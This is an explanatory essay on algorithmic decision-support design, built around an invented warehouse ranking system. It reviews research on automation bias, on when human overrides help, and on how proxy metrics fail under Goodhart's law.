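# Designing AI decision systems that inform human decisions instead of making them

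## What it means for a system to inform a decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation for a decision that formally remains the person's to make. Judges use such systems when setting bail, doctors when reading mammograms, employment offices when sorting job seekers, and managers when deciding which workers to discipline. Some systems use machine learning, while others do arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand. The decision-maker is the person with formal authority to decide after seeing the output, and the arrangement depends on this person actually deciding.

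A system can inform a decision through several kinds of output. A dashboard is a screen that shows measurements side by side. A score reduces a case to one number or category, often an estimate of how likely something is to happen. A recommendation names an action. All of them use at least one metric, a number that stands for something an organisation cares about, such as items picked per hour as a stand-in for good work. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

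The EU's AI Act likewise lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as separate outputs of an AI system. But even software that takes a person's input and produces a recommendation on its own has "some degree of independence of action", according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

### The warehouse

The running example is an invented warehouse where 1,000 pickers collect items for customers' orders and scan each item with a handheld device. Software uses the scans to calculate each picker's items per hour, ranks the pickers at the end of every week, and flags the lowest 5% for possible discipline. It therefore flags fifty people a week, no matter how well the pickers have worked as a group.

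Each flagged name goes to the picker's shift manager. Company policy makes the manager the decision-maker, with the authority to issue a warning or let the matter drop. A picker who contests a warning can take it to an appeal reviewer, a different person who looks at the decision afresh. On paper, the software decides nothing. Every warning requires a manager's signature, but the signature alone does not show who made the decision.

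### Four stages that software can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate, and how far. It divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate one stage heavily and leave the next to people.

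| Output | What the software does | Furthest stage it automates | What remains for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Displays scans, hours and scanner faults for each picker | Gathering information, plus some analysis if it shows averages | Working out what the figures mean and whether to act |
| Risk score | Estimates the chance that a picker will miss next month's target | Analysing information | Choosing what to do about the estimate, if anything |
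| Ranked list | Orders pickers by items per hour and flags the lowest 5% | Analysing information; with the flag, part of selecting an action | Accepting or rejecting each proposed case |
| Automatic dismissal | Ends a picker's employment when the rate falls below a set level | Carrying out the action | Nothing, until someone appeals |

The ranked list is harder to classify. Putting 1,000 people in order is analysis, but drawing a line under the lowest fifty proposes them for discipline and drops the other 950 from the manager's view. The analysis also shapes the decision. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a system helps define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, as when need becomes a predicted cost or merit becomes a score. In the warehouse, good work has already come to mean items per hour by the time a manager opens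 the list.

The difference between analysing and selecting can matter a lot, even when a recommendation adds only a rule for interpreting a score, as Kentucky's courts show. From March 2011 the state scored defendants on twelve questions about matters such as pending cases and earlier failures to appear in court, and judges learned whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the legislature left the scoring unchanged but added a recommendation against money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) for anyone at low or moderate risk.

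Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after the law, and found that the recommendation alone increased decisions against money bail by 30–40% among cases near the cut-off. The estimate accounts for judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to consider them. This is a large effect, but it left judges considerable discretion. Just before the law, they had decided against money bail in only 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, so even a 50% increase would have meant that they followed the recommendation only about half the time.

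### A test for informing and determining

The four stages describe software, so they don't show whether the person at the end of the process decides anything. Two offices can run the same program and treat its output quite differently. A practical test is whether the decision would change if the decision-maker had good evidence that the output was wrong or irrelevant in the case at hand. If it would, the system informs the decision. Otherwise, the system determines it.

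Suppose a system lists the lowest-ranked 5% of warehouse pickers each week, and a manager decides whether to send them warnings. One picker is on the list for a week when her scanner was offline for most of two shifts, and the manager has the fault log. If the manager drops the case, the list has informed the decision, but if the manager sends the warning anyway, the list has determined the outcome and the manager has only approved it.

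The rate at which people follow a system's recommendations does not by itself show whether the system informs their decisions or makes them. Police in Spain use a system called Viogén to assess the risk of domestic violence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites an external audit that found officers followed Viogén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The rate could be that high because the tool was accurate and the officers were attentive, or because officers had stopped reading the files. It could also reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss what the system did not flag. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the cases in which officers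 had evidence against the recommendation.

A system should not pass the test merely because the manager never sees evidence that conflicts with its output. A manager who sees only a name and a rate has no such evidence, so the list determines the outcome as surely as if the manager had the fault log and ignored it. If the procedure allows action only on flagged names, the list also determines the outcome for the 950 pickers the software did not flag. A manager could not act even on good evidence that one of them was skipping safety checks to keep up speed.

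Real cases that come close to the test are rare, because nobody would deliberately show wrong scores to people making grave decisions. A technical fault did so by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children, but for a time the software calculated some of its inputs wrongly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with recalculated ones. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation where the correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest.

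The workers could not see the correct score, so they must have been responding to something else. They had the call itself and could still open the administrative records that supplied the software's inputs. By the test, the score informed these decisions. However, the workers caught scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high, where a clear difference appeared only in the highest range. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

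### How advice becomes the decision

A system can pass this test in its first month and fail it a year later, even if its code stays the same, because the procedure around it has changed.

A system can end up making decisions through a default. For example, the warehouse's personnel office might try to save managers some typing by drafting all fifty warning letters in advance and sending them on Friday afternoon unless a manager cancels. If the manager does nothing, even because they are off sick that week, everyone on the list is disciplined. The Kentucky recommendation was weaker than this because a judge still had to make an order in each case, but it still changed decisions.

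A threshold that triggers action influences decisions more openly. In Allegheny County, a call is labelled "mandatory screen-in" if it scores 18 or more for the risk that a child will later be placed outside the home, and a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval. Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have reached that score; afterwards they investigated 71%. Yet they investigated only 66% of the calls that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. The label was not strictly mandatory, because workers could close a labelled case with a supervisor's approval, and they did. If supervisors had refused every request, the score would have determined the outcome.

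Some universities have based promotions on a minimum h-index, a metric that gives a researcher a score of, say, 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The Leiden Manifesto, a set of ten principles for research assessment that Hicks, Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, criticized this practice. Its first principle is that metrics should support expert judgement and never replace it, and that assessors remain responsible for their assessments. Hicks and Wouters think metrics can correct biases in peer review, provided that assessors don't let the metrics make the decision.

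Even without a rule that limits managers' discretion, a heavy workload can leave them too little time to do more than approve the system's output. If a fair review of one flagged picker takes twenty minutes (reading the record, checking the fault log, talking to the picker), reviewing fifty pickers a week takes nearly seventeen hours. A company that allots two hours for the whole list leaves the manager less than two and a half minutes per picker, which is enough time to do little except sign. Poland's employment offices had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare claimants' reported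 income against tax data and issued debt notices, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

The last route is a penalty for disagreeing. Some Polish managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. More often the penalty is informal and one-sided. In Albright's reading of the Kentucky result, a judge who follows the recommendation and releases someone who then offends can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation, while a judge who departs from it takes the blame alone. The warehouse could produce the same effect if the company counted each manager's overrides and asked about them at the annual review, but never asked about the warnings the manager signed. Managers would learn that signing a warning is safer than overriding it.

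An organisation may have a decent reason to discourage overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A company with similar evidence about its managers may be right to let the software decide, but it should admit that it is doing so and defend that choice. It should not make it hard for managers to disagree with the software and then cite their signatures as proof that they made the decisions.

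### Meaningful and effective oversight

A person can therefore hold a decision without improving it, but the EDPS definitions of meaningful and effective oversight require them to improve it. The EDPS defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The oversight is meaningful when that involvement makes the decisions better and is more than a formality or a symbolic gesture. It is effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions more reliable and accountable. The definitions overlap a good deal, but roughly, "meaningful" concerns the person's part in the decision, and "effective" concerns what happens to people as a result.

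Both senses of oversight require more than the test does. A shift manager might respond to every fault log but spare friends, and so make worse decisions than the list alone would have produced. That manager decides, but does not provide oversight in either sense. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the overseer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to depart from the output, and intentions that fit the role. The manager who spares friends does not meet the condition on intentions, and the one with two and a half minutes per case lacks the relevant information, whatever the policy allows.

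Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating by itself and design safeguards to match. Whether a court would call the result an automated decision is a separate legal question. Under this presumption, the warehouse company should treat each week's list as fifty disciplinary decisions made by its software until it can show that a fault log on the desk changes what happens to the picker.

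## When a person's judgement improves the outcome

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have often been more accurate. In this research, clinical prediction is a professional's judgement after studying a case, while statistical prediction applies a fixed formula to recorded facts about the case. Paul Meehl published the founding book in 1954, and other researchers pooled later studies in meta-analyses in 2000, 2006 and 2013. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) write that statistical models can often be more accurate than human experts on average.

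Meehl's own claim went further. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) formalise it as a formula doing better than a doctor both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. On that view, the doctor misses more patients who have the disease and also raises more false alarms, so the difference is not just in how cautious each one is.

Part of the formula's advantage is consistency. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found in bail records that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct (mainly failing to appear in court) at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that this model did better than the judges. It had copied their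 priorities, but presumably not the inconsistency caused by tiredness or by reactions to the previous case.

Meehl also described an exception, the "broken leg" case. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but a friend who knows he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction for today. Designers of decision-support systems have to find out how often such cases come up, and whether the decision-maker can tell them from cases that merely look unusual.

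### Better than the person, worse than the system

A decision-support system can succeed by two standards. It achieves augmentation if a person makes better decisions with it than alone, and synergy if the person and the software together also outperform the software alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone, but did not outperform the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

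| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The figures are values of Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare experiments that measured different things:

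g = J × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate the gap. Suppose managers working alone judge 70 of 100 disciplinary cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 would mean that managers with the software average about 75. If the software alone got 79 right, a g of −0.35 would mean that managers using it average between three and four fewer correct cases than the software alone.

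The two 2026 figures come from different sets of experiments, because only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids from the 2026 analysis, so a list like the warehouse's would not have qualified. The 2024 analysis is more relevant to that list. Their agreement is still some evidence, since the two analyses share almost no studies and cover different technology.

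Whether a person improves on an AI's results depends heavily on which of them is better alone. In the 2024 data, people working with AI did better than either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Both results appeared in one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

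Researchers found in 2026 that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were at the task, chiefly in tasks that involve choosing among set options. The people who gain most from a system's help may therefore also do the most damage when they depart from its advice. For example, a manager who is shown a score can make much better decisions than before, but still worse ones than if the score had been followed every time.

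Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the 2026 data, both augmentation and synergy tended to be greater when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. The 2024 data included only three experiments that did this, too few to tell whether it helped. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in further ways. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 data but made no significant difference in the 2024 data.

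These averages do not predict what will happen in a particular office. About 93% of the variation between the 2026 results reflects real differences between them rather than sampling error. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results were not published. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the synergy deficit from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remains statistically significant. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The direction of the result seems solid, given the earlier analysis, but its size seems uncertain.

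### What an override has to achieve

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an imaginary hospital where an AI tool gets 90% of diagnoses right and doctors get 80% right. The question is how often those doctors will know which of the tool's diagnoses to reject.

The arithmetic is simplest when there are only two possible answers, such as "warn" and "don't warn". If errors are also independent, the person is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. Both are then right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases, and the other combinations are calculated the same way.

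| Out of 100 cases | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

The person and the system disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of them. A person who always follows the system gets 90 cases right, and one who always keeps their own view gets 80. Tossing a coin at each disagreement would get 85 right on average. Choosing correctly every time would get 98 right, so the person's judgement can add at most eight correct cases to the system's 90.

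Someone who knows only the two accuracy rates should therefore never override the system, because it is right in 69% of the disagreements. To do better, the person needs a sign that the system is wrong in the particular case. Campagner and colleagues similarly conclude that, in general, synergy depends on whether the person or the system can identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a dominance trap, where a strong advantage for the algorithm discourages people from correcting it, so its remaining mistakes are the ones people are least likely to catch.

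A person and a system that read the same records are unlikely to make independent errors. If the person were wrong in every case the system got wrong, plus ten more, they would disagree in only ten cases, and the system would be right in all of them. Taking more care at the moment of decision would not help that person beat the system. Adding a second person who sees different evidence could help more than adding a clever one who sees the same records.

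The same reasoning gives a rule for judging overrides from a log. Suppose a decision-maker overrides N recommendations and a share p of these overrides is right. With two possible answers, each right override turns a wrong decision into a right one, and each wrong override does the reverse. The change in the number of correct decisions is

Np − N(1 − p) = N(2p − 1)

When there are two possible answers, overrides help if more than half of them are right. The person who insists on their own view in all 26 disagreements is right in eight, so p, the share of overrides that are right, is about 0.31, and the total falls by 10, from 90 to 80. With more than two possible answers, the override and the recommendation can both be wrong, so the change is the number of correct overrides minus the number of overridden recommendations that were correct.

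Counting correct decisions treats all errors as equally bad, and they seldom are. Let W be the cost of warning a picker who did nothing wrong, and M the cost of letting a picker off who deserved a warning. A manager who drops a flagged case avoids W if the override is right and incurs M if it is wrong, so the net benefit of N such overrides is

N[pW − (1 − p)M]

which is positive when p is greater than M ÷ (W + M). If the company considers an unjust warning three times as bad as a missed one, overrides in the picker's favour pay off once more than a quarter are right. A manager who drops 20 cases and is right about eight leaves the company with four fewer correct decisions, but the eight unjust warnings avoided count for 24 and the twelve missed ones for only 12. An override in the other direction, where the manager warns a picker the software had cleared, would have to be right more than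 three-quarters of the time.

The company should set these costs before it looks at the log. Otherwise anyone can later choose a ratio that makes either the managers or the software look good.

### Overrides in courts, firms and child protection

In practice, nobody may ever learn which overrides were right. For example, a judge who detains a defendant against the algorithm's advice cannot find out whether the defendant would have come back to court.

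Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US, who saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others, so the researchers could use the people released by lenient judges to estimate what similar people detained by strict judges would have done if released. They then compared each judge's misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest) with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They held that share equal because otherwise a lenient judge would have looked like an unskilled one.

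The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random overrides would have. The 10% who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The sample had only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so any description of the good ones is tentative.

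*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) resembles the warehouse case more closely. It covers 15 firms that recruited for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

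Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for the mix of scores among their applicants. Retention mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training. However, the evidence is weaker than a trial would give because the managers themselves chose how many exceptions to make. The researchers also had no record of job offers, so a manager whose top-scoring applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who ignored the test.

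Evidence from shops is thinner, but Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that store workers can improve on automated stock ordering by moving deliveries to less busy days. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites this finding among cases where skilled people used context the algorithm lacked.

Grimon and Mills ran a field experiment in child protection with a sample of 4,681. In a US county, teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could open a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk of a child entering foster care within two years. For the rest, they worked as before. The teams were free to ignore the score, and consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

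Children in the group with scores had 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a drop of 6 percentage points. The teams did not achieve this by investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score summed up the family's history and left them more time for what it did not cover, such as the new allegation and which adult had custody. The gains were concentrated in the more complicated reports. Some of the workers had also helped design the tool and knew what went into it, unlike workers in some offices that buy a score.

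This is strong evidence of augmentation, because chance alone decided which families had a score. The evidence of synergy is weaker, because the algorithm didn't decide any cases alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate the best it could have done. In their January 2025 text, they report that people using the algorithm compared favourably with that estimate, though the comparison was imprecise. In the abstract they revised in August 2025, they state without qualification that people using the algorithm outperformed the algorithm alone. They also calculate that requiring an investigation for every score above some threshold would probably not have helped, since people using the algorithm were good at recognising high-scoring children who were in little danger. That is a reason to be wary of labels like Allegheny County's "mandatory screen-in".

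A second child-protection trial also found benefits, but in a different way. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. With the score, supervisors arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and later received fewer reports of maltreatment. Reports are a less direct measure of harm than injuries, especially when some of the children have left home, but together the two trials are good evidence that advice to child-protection workers can help.

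A trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American bail score, found no difference in error rates across 1,891 cases between decisions made with the score's recommendations and those made without them. When the recommendations were provided, decisions followed them about 70% of the time. Grimon and Mills note that the trial covered a single judge. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the recommendations alone contained more errors than unaided human decisions because they called for cash bail too often. The algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judge here. A company that buys a score therefore cannot assume it will be more accurate than the people using it.

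### Reasons that do not rest on the average

Even if a fair test shows that the software alone makes more correct decisions than managers who use it, managers may still argue that they have information the software lacks, that they are pursuing an aim it leaves out, or that somebody has to answer for what happens to the picker. Each of these arguments can be checked and may turn out to be right.

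Knowing more helps only if the extra knowledge predicts something. Guo and colleagues define the value of a piece of information V, to someone who already has a set of decisions D, as the gain from using both in the best possible way:

value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

where R is the expected payoff to an ideal decision-maker. In the warehouse, suppose the list is wrong about 12 of the 50 pickers it flags in a week. The log shows scanner faults for ten of the 50, and eight of those ten did nothing wrong. Dropping all ten cases corrects eight decisions and spoils two, so the errors fall from 12 to six. The log is worth six decisions a week at most, since a real manager may forget to open it or see a fault in every slow shift.

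The company could also give the log to the software and get the same six decisions without a manager. Private information therefore justifies a human decision only when nobody could have recorded it in a usable form beforehand, as when a picker loses an hour helping an injured colleague. People can also rely on the wrong factors when they add their own judgement. When Angelova and colleagues asked judges what they considered in setting money bail, the successful ones stressed mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race.

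The argument from aims is stronger where the law or the organisation has more than one aim. Bail judges in that city could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, so researchers could mark their decisions right or wrong. A judge passing sentence may also weigh punishment and deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), which found that always following an algorithm's sentencing advice in Virginia would probably have meant less prison and slightly more reoffending. Measuring the algorithm's accuracy cannot show whether that is an improvement.

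People who justify overriding a system by appealing to another aim should be able to name that aim so that someone can measure it. Managers in the hiring study might have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, so Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour for the roughly one quarter of hires with that data. They found no sign that exceptions raised it. Angelova and colleagues recalculated their results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, and found similar results for the judges. If a warehouse manager claims to be protecting safety, the company can check whether the pickers whose cases the manager dropped had fewer accidents.

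A rule can sometimes settle even a real disagreement over aims without a fresh judgement each time. The company can decide once whether helping colleagues excuses a low rate and write the answer into its policy. If it leaves the question to shift managers, two pickers who did the same thing may get different answers depending on which manager was on duty.

Of the arguments for involving a person, answerability is the hardest to dismiss with accuracy figures. A picker can ask a manager for reasons, tell them something new and complain about them by name. In-Mind reports growing evidence that people feel more comfortable with automated decisions when a person takes part. But patients may wrongly assume that the doctor can explain the tool's diagnosis, or that the hospital allows the doctor to change it. Their comfort is then unjustified, and it may help the hospital sell a worse service.

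A manager is answerable for a warning if they can give the picker a reason beyond the picker's place on the list, can change the outcome, and will face consequences for a careless decision. A recommendation may weaken those consequences if managers can shift some of the blame onto it, as Albright suggests Kentucky's judges did. An organisation that keeps a person in the decision so that someone is answerable would then undermine that purpose by adding a recommendation. It could instead make one senior manager answerable for the whole rule and give pickers a real appeal, without requiring anyone to sign each warning.

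### Automate, advise, divide or do without

A designer can turn all this into a procedure, and should run it before the system goes live, while it is still easy to drop the system.

1. Write down what counts as a right decision, how costly each kind of error is, and who will establish the truth afterwards without seeing the recommendation. If the organisation cannot agree on what counts as right, leave the decision to people and do not issue a recommendation.
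2. Test people alone, the system alone, and people with the system on comparable cases, preferably in a randomised trial. Include cases the software would never have raised.
3. If people alone do best, or the system's advantage is too small to pay for itself, use no system. If people with the system do best, use it to advise them.
4. If the system alone does best, sort the overrides by the reason people gave. Where one kind of case passes the cost threshold, divide the task: people decide those cases, with the software perhaps withholding its recommendation, and the system handles the rest.
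5. If no kind of case passes, automate where the law allows it, with an appeal. Keep a person in charge only if one of the reasons above has survived its test, and state how much accuracy the organisation is giving up.

Suppose the company reviews 200 flagged cases from the warehouse in full and finds that 150 pickers deserved a warning. Managers with the list drop 40 of these cases and are right to drop 16 of them. In the table, avoiding an unjust warning is worth three and missing a deserved one is worth minus one.

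| Manager's reason for dropping the case | Overrides | Right | Change in correct decisions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner fault or blocked aisle | 12 | 10 | +8 | +28 |
| Anything else | 28 | 6 | −16 | −4 |
| All overrides | 40 | 16 | −8 | +24 |

With the managers involved, the number of correct decisions falls from 150 to 142, but the net benefit is greater than with the list alone once the company accounts for the harm of unjust warnings. Both measures are highest when managers decide only the cases with a documented fault or obstruction and the company follows the list for the rest. This gives 158 correct decisions and a net benefit of 28.

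That does not justify automatic warnings for everyone else on the list. Forty of the 200 flagged pickers would still receive a warning they did not deserve. The comparison also covers only two options, accepting the list or letting managers correct it. The company has not yet tested managers who choose their own cases without the software. If those managers do better than the divided system at a cost the company can afford, the company should not use the list.

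## Choosing a metric and finding where it fails

The warehouse's software can't directly measure which pickers deserve a warning, so it uses items per hour as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters but is hard to measure. The company has to find out how closely this proxy tracks good work, and whether that changes once pickers know that a low rate can lead to a warning.

### From an aim to a metric

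1. State the aim in words, without a number in it. For the warehouse it might be that customers get the right items, undamaged and on time, and that nobody gets hurt. Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) quotes similar advice from Caitlin Collins of Betterworks: name the outcome first, then the behaviour that leads to it, and only then the activities to track. Her company sells performance-management software, but the order makes sense. A company that starts from the data it already has will tend to adopt whatever is easy to count.
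2. List what the proxy leaves out. Items per hour omits wrong items, breakages, heavy goods, long walks, safety checks and time spent helping colleagues. Pickers will probably think of things that managers miss, so the company should ask them.
3. Check the proxy against cases judged in full. Two experienced supervisors read the complete records of a random sample of pickers, without seeing their rates, and decide who did good work.
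4. Decide what people may use the metric for. A rate that is good enough for offering someone training may be too poor for discipline, because an unnecessary training day does much less harm than an unjust warning.
5. Set a date on which the company will retire the metric unless it passes the third step again. The Leiden Manifesto similarly asks assessors to review their indicators regularly and update them.

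The sample in the third step has to include pickers the software did not flag, because reviewing only flagged cases would not show how many pickers it missed. Suppose 38 of the 50 pickers on a typical week's list, or 76%, deserve a warning. The supervisors also read the records of 190 of the other 950 pickers and find 19 who deserve one. That implies about 95 such pickers among the 950, so the list catches only 38 out of about 133, or about 29%.

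### A wrong proxy

Some proxies are wrong from the start, before anyone has a reason to game them. American health systems used commercial software to choose patients for an extra-care programme intended for people with complex health needs. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care in the coming year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital.

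The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care. Because the software correctly predicted this lower spending, it gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients.

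Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with a second measure of need, the number of active chronic conditions, within each racial group. Testing how well the software predicted cost could not have exposed it. When they trained a model to predict those conditions instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%. Doctors could enrol patients who scored below the automatic cut-off, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

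The warehouse can make the same comparison by aisle. If furniture pickers and paperback pickers have equal rates, but supervisors who read the full records consistently judge the furniture pickers to be better, the metric partly measures the size of the goods.

### Work that nobody measures

Even a perfectly accurate metric can do damage if it covers only part of a job. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort between tasks the employer can measure and tasks it cannot.

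In a simple version for the warehouse, a picker puts effort s into speed and c into care. Both are measured from what the picker would do without any incentive, so a negative c means less care than usual. The effort has a personal cost:

cost = ½s² + ½c² + k·s·c

The number k, between 0 and 1, represents how much the two compete. With a high k, a picker who is hurrying finds it much harder to be careful as well. If the company attaches a reward b to each unit of speed and nothing to care, the picker does best by choosing

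s = b ÷ (1 − k²) and c = −k·s

so each extra unit of speed removes k units of care. Let a unit of speed be worth S to the company and a unit of care be worth C. The best reward for speed is then

b = (S − k·C) ÷ (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

where r is how strongly the picker dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the luck in the measured rate. The bottom of the fraction contains a familiar reason for weak incentives: rewarding a noisy measure makes people's pay or jobs depend on chance. The top adds the cost of lost care. If k is 0.5 and care is worth twice as much as speed, the top is zero, and the company should attach no reward to speed at all. Better scanners would not change that, since they reduce only σ². The threat of a warning has the same effect as a reward here, because it too gives the picker a reason to favour speed.

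Nobody can look up k for a real warehouse, so the model is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its exact size. It also suggests changing the job itself. Holmström and Milgrom show that it can help to separate easily measured tasks from hard-to-measure ones into different jobs, so that strong incentives for the first do not draw effort away from the second. The warehouse could give safety checks and restocking to people it does not rank by speed.

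Schools have had this problem with tests. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Brian Jacob studied Chicago schools after the city attached consequences to pupils' reading and maths results. Scores on those tests rose sharply, but schools also shifted effort away from science and social studies, which had lower stakes, and placed more pupils in special education. A company can look for the same shift by sampling work it does not reward, for example by inspecting fifty random orders a month for damage. A warehouse should also check injuries, which critics have long blamed on rate targets.

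### Goodhart's law and its four variants

People judged by a metric may neglect unmeasured work, and they may also find ways to raise the number without doing the work it stands for. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded or punished by it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social indicators and added that heavy use of an indicator in decisions also corrupts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, when a school drills pupils for a test, the scores become misleading and the teaching gets worse.

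Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms, only one of which involves cheating.

| Variant | Mechanism | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so selecting extreme scores also selects errors and luck | The fastest picker of the week is good, but also had small items and clear aisles |
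| Extremal | The relation between proxy and goal changes outside the usual range | Up to 120 items an hour, faster pickers are better organised; at 170 they are running |
| Causal | Something else produces both the proxy and the goal, so raising one does not raise the other | Experience makes pickers fast and accurate; hurrying a newcomer supplies no experience |
| Adversarial | People manipulate the proxy | Pickers take the light orders and leave the heavy ones for colleagues |

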